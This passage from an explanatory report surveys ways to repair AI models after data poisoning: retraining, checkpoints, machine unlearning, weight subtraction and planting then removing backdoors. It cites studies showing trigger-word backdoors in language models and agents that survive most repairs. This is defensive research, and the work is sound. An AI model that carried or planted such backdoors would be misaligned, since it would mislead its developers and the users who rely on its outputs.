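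In case B, even one full retraining could be too expensive. The developer could instead train a small model on 1 million of the 100 million documents, but would then have to choose how many of the 250 planted documents to include. Including all of them would make their share 100 times larger than in the real data, and keeping the share the same would leave only two or three. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, which is a reason to include all 250.

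If the small model learns the unwanted behaviour, the documents can teach it, but the original model could still have learned it elsewhere. If the small model doesn't learn it, that proves little, because the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted worked much better in larger models.

### Four ways to repair a model

| Remedy | Computation | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | As much as the first time | The dataset, with the poison removed | The model relearns any poison that nobody found |
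| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | The share of training after the checkpoint | A copy of the model saved before it read the poison | Saves little if the model read the poison early |
| Further training on clean data | Up to 10% of the original in the main tests | Clean data | Often leaves backdoors in place |
| Machine unlearning | Up to 10% of the original in the main tests | Usually the poisoned records | Results vary with the attack |

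Full retraining is the obvious choice in case A, where it takes little compute and the investigator knows all 400 labels. The developer has to retrain model 2 first, then use it to relabel dataset S, and only then retrain model 4.

Restarting from a checkpoint works well if the poison entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the model from before that stage. It is nearly useless in case B. If the 250 documents are scattered at random among 100 million, the first appears, on average, after 0.4% of training, and a checkpoint from before that point has hardly learned anything.

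A developer can prepare for deletions by splitting the dataset into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. As *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) explains, removing a record then requires retraining only the model trained on it. This method, SISA, works better for deleting a single record than for removing scattered poison. With 20 parts, each would almost certainly contain some of the 400 swapped labels, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also considers the method's overhead prohibitive for large language models.

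### Eight unlearning methods that left poison behind

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records. Researchers developed it largely to handle privacy requests and often suggested that it could remove poison too. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* by poisoning models and then trying to repair them.

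The researchers tested eight methods under conditions very favourable to an investigator, including a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation. One method was simply further training on the clean data. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

The first attack was meant to lower the classifier's accuracy on all pictures. These are the results with 1,250 of 50,000 training pictures poisoned:

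| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with its old self on the poisoned records only | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.26% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned records | 10% (guessing) |
| Full retraining | 89.24% |

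Further training on clean data recovered most of the lost performance, but three of the methods left the model worse than the poison had. The other attacks were harder to undo. In one, slightly altered training pictures made the classifier mislabel specific pictures chosen by the attacker. In another, a trigger word such as "Disney" made GPT-2 give the attacker's chosen verdict on a review. No method completely removed either attack. Reversing the training steps helped against the altered pictures but not the trigger word.

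Such attacks typically still worked after further training on clean data, while the model's general accuracy was close to normal. A developer who checks only accuracy after a repair could therefore release a model that still has its backdoor.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why a short repair doesn't fully remove the effect of poison. The first is that poison moves the model's parameters further than the same amount of clean data does, too far for a short repair to move them all the way back. The second is that poison moves them in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data does little to reverse it. Experiments with much simpler models supported both explanations, which makes them plausible for large networks but doesn't prove them.

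The same team devised a test for unlearning. Before training, the developer adds faint random noise to some pictures and keeps a copy of the noise. After unlearning those pictures, the developer calculates how the model's loss would change with each pixel and compares this with the saved noise. If unlearning has worked, the two should be unrelated. Most of the methods had passed a standard privacy test, but none passed this one on every task.

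Later work mostly agrees that the results depend on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) tried to remove flipped labels and backdoors from an image classifier and found that success varied considerably with the type of poison and the set-up. One method kept the model accurate with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, considers poison an especially good test because a model can stop repeating a record and still show the behavior it learned from it.

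### When the investigator has found only part of the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues measure every other method against full retraining, but retraining is reliable only if the investigator has found all the poison. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using random wrong labels, swaps between two classes as in case A, and a backdoor trigger. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the corrupted pictures to each repair method. On average, models retrained without the known bad pictures correctly classified 53.61% of the corrupted ones, compared with 35.33% for models with no repair.

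How much harm missed examples can do depends on the type of corruption. A random wrong label left in the data mostly affects one picture, but a few remaining pictures with a trigger can teach the model the whole backdoor again. If the investigator in case B finds 200 of the 250 documents, the other 50 may be enough to restore the backdoor.

Their own method, REM, raised the average to 81.16%. It adds spare neurons to the model and removes the known poison's effect from the original part. It then trains on the full dataset, steering corrupted records into the spare neurons, and deletes those neurons. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 90%, the same as after retraining. The tests covered only small image classifiers, so it is unknown how well REM would work on language models.

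Most other unlearning methods also need a nearly complete list of the manipulated records. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), they get worse rapidly when the investigator has identified less than 80% of those records, which would be fewer than 320 labels in case A or 200 documents in case B.

### Subtracting what the poison taught

Rezaei and colleagues found a better use for old checkpoints than restarting from them. Their method trains an old checkpoint on the bad records alone, measures how its internal numbers change, and subtracts that change from the finished model:

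repaired model = finished model − α × (checkpoint after the bad records − checkpoint before)

Suppose a model has two parameters, and training on the bad records moves the checkpoint from (1, 2) to (1.3, 1.9), a change of (0.3, −0.1). If the finished model is at (4, 5), subtracting that change with correction strength α = 1 gives a repaired model at (3.7, 5.1). The repaired model keeps nearly everything learned after the checkpoint, which the developer would lose by going back to the checkpoint.

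They tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned false statements about well-known people and things. The false statements had lowered its score on questions about those people and things from 64.80% to 44.31%. The subtraction raised the score to 63.95%, while the best of five other methods reached 49.19%. With another model, even using a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier recovered two thirds of the loss. On a test about fictional authors, however, old checkpoints worked less well than recent ones.

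This result is much better than those of 2024, but the poison was false information introduced late in training, and the method was given all of it. Nobody has shown that the method removes a backdoor planted in web text.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for investigators who have lost the training data. The method needs only a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption, so the investigator must still know what the corruption looks like. The paper reports that the method nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the model. Results may differ between tasks, since a related subtraction that used only the finished model left the Llama model at 44.50%, practically unrepaired.

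### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

An investigator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger has no examples to give an unlearning method. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors with other triggers. They suggest that developers plant their own backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Their experiments covered three model families and included backdoors planted during initial training, as in case B. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding data and then removing it.

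*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents. Planting the developer's own backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and then removing the planted one eliminated almost all the rest. When a model had several hidden backdoors, removing a known one also removed 52 of the other 60 (87%). The remaining eight survived, which is a problem because a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't tell whether it has been removed.

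If the investigator in case B knows the trigger phrase, the developer can block inputs that contain it while testing a repair. The test should cover variants of the phrase and every fine-tuned copy on the lineage list. The developer should also repeat the test after any later fine-tuning, which can bring back behaviour that the repair only seemed to remove.
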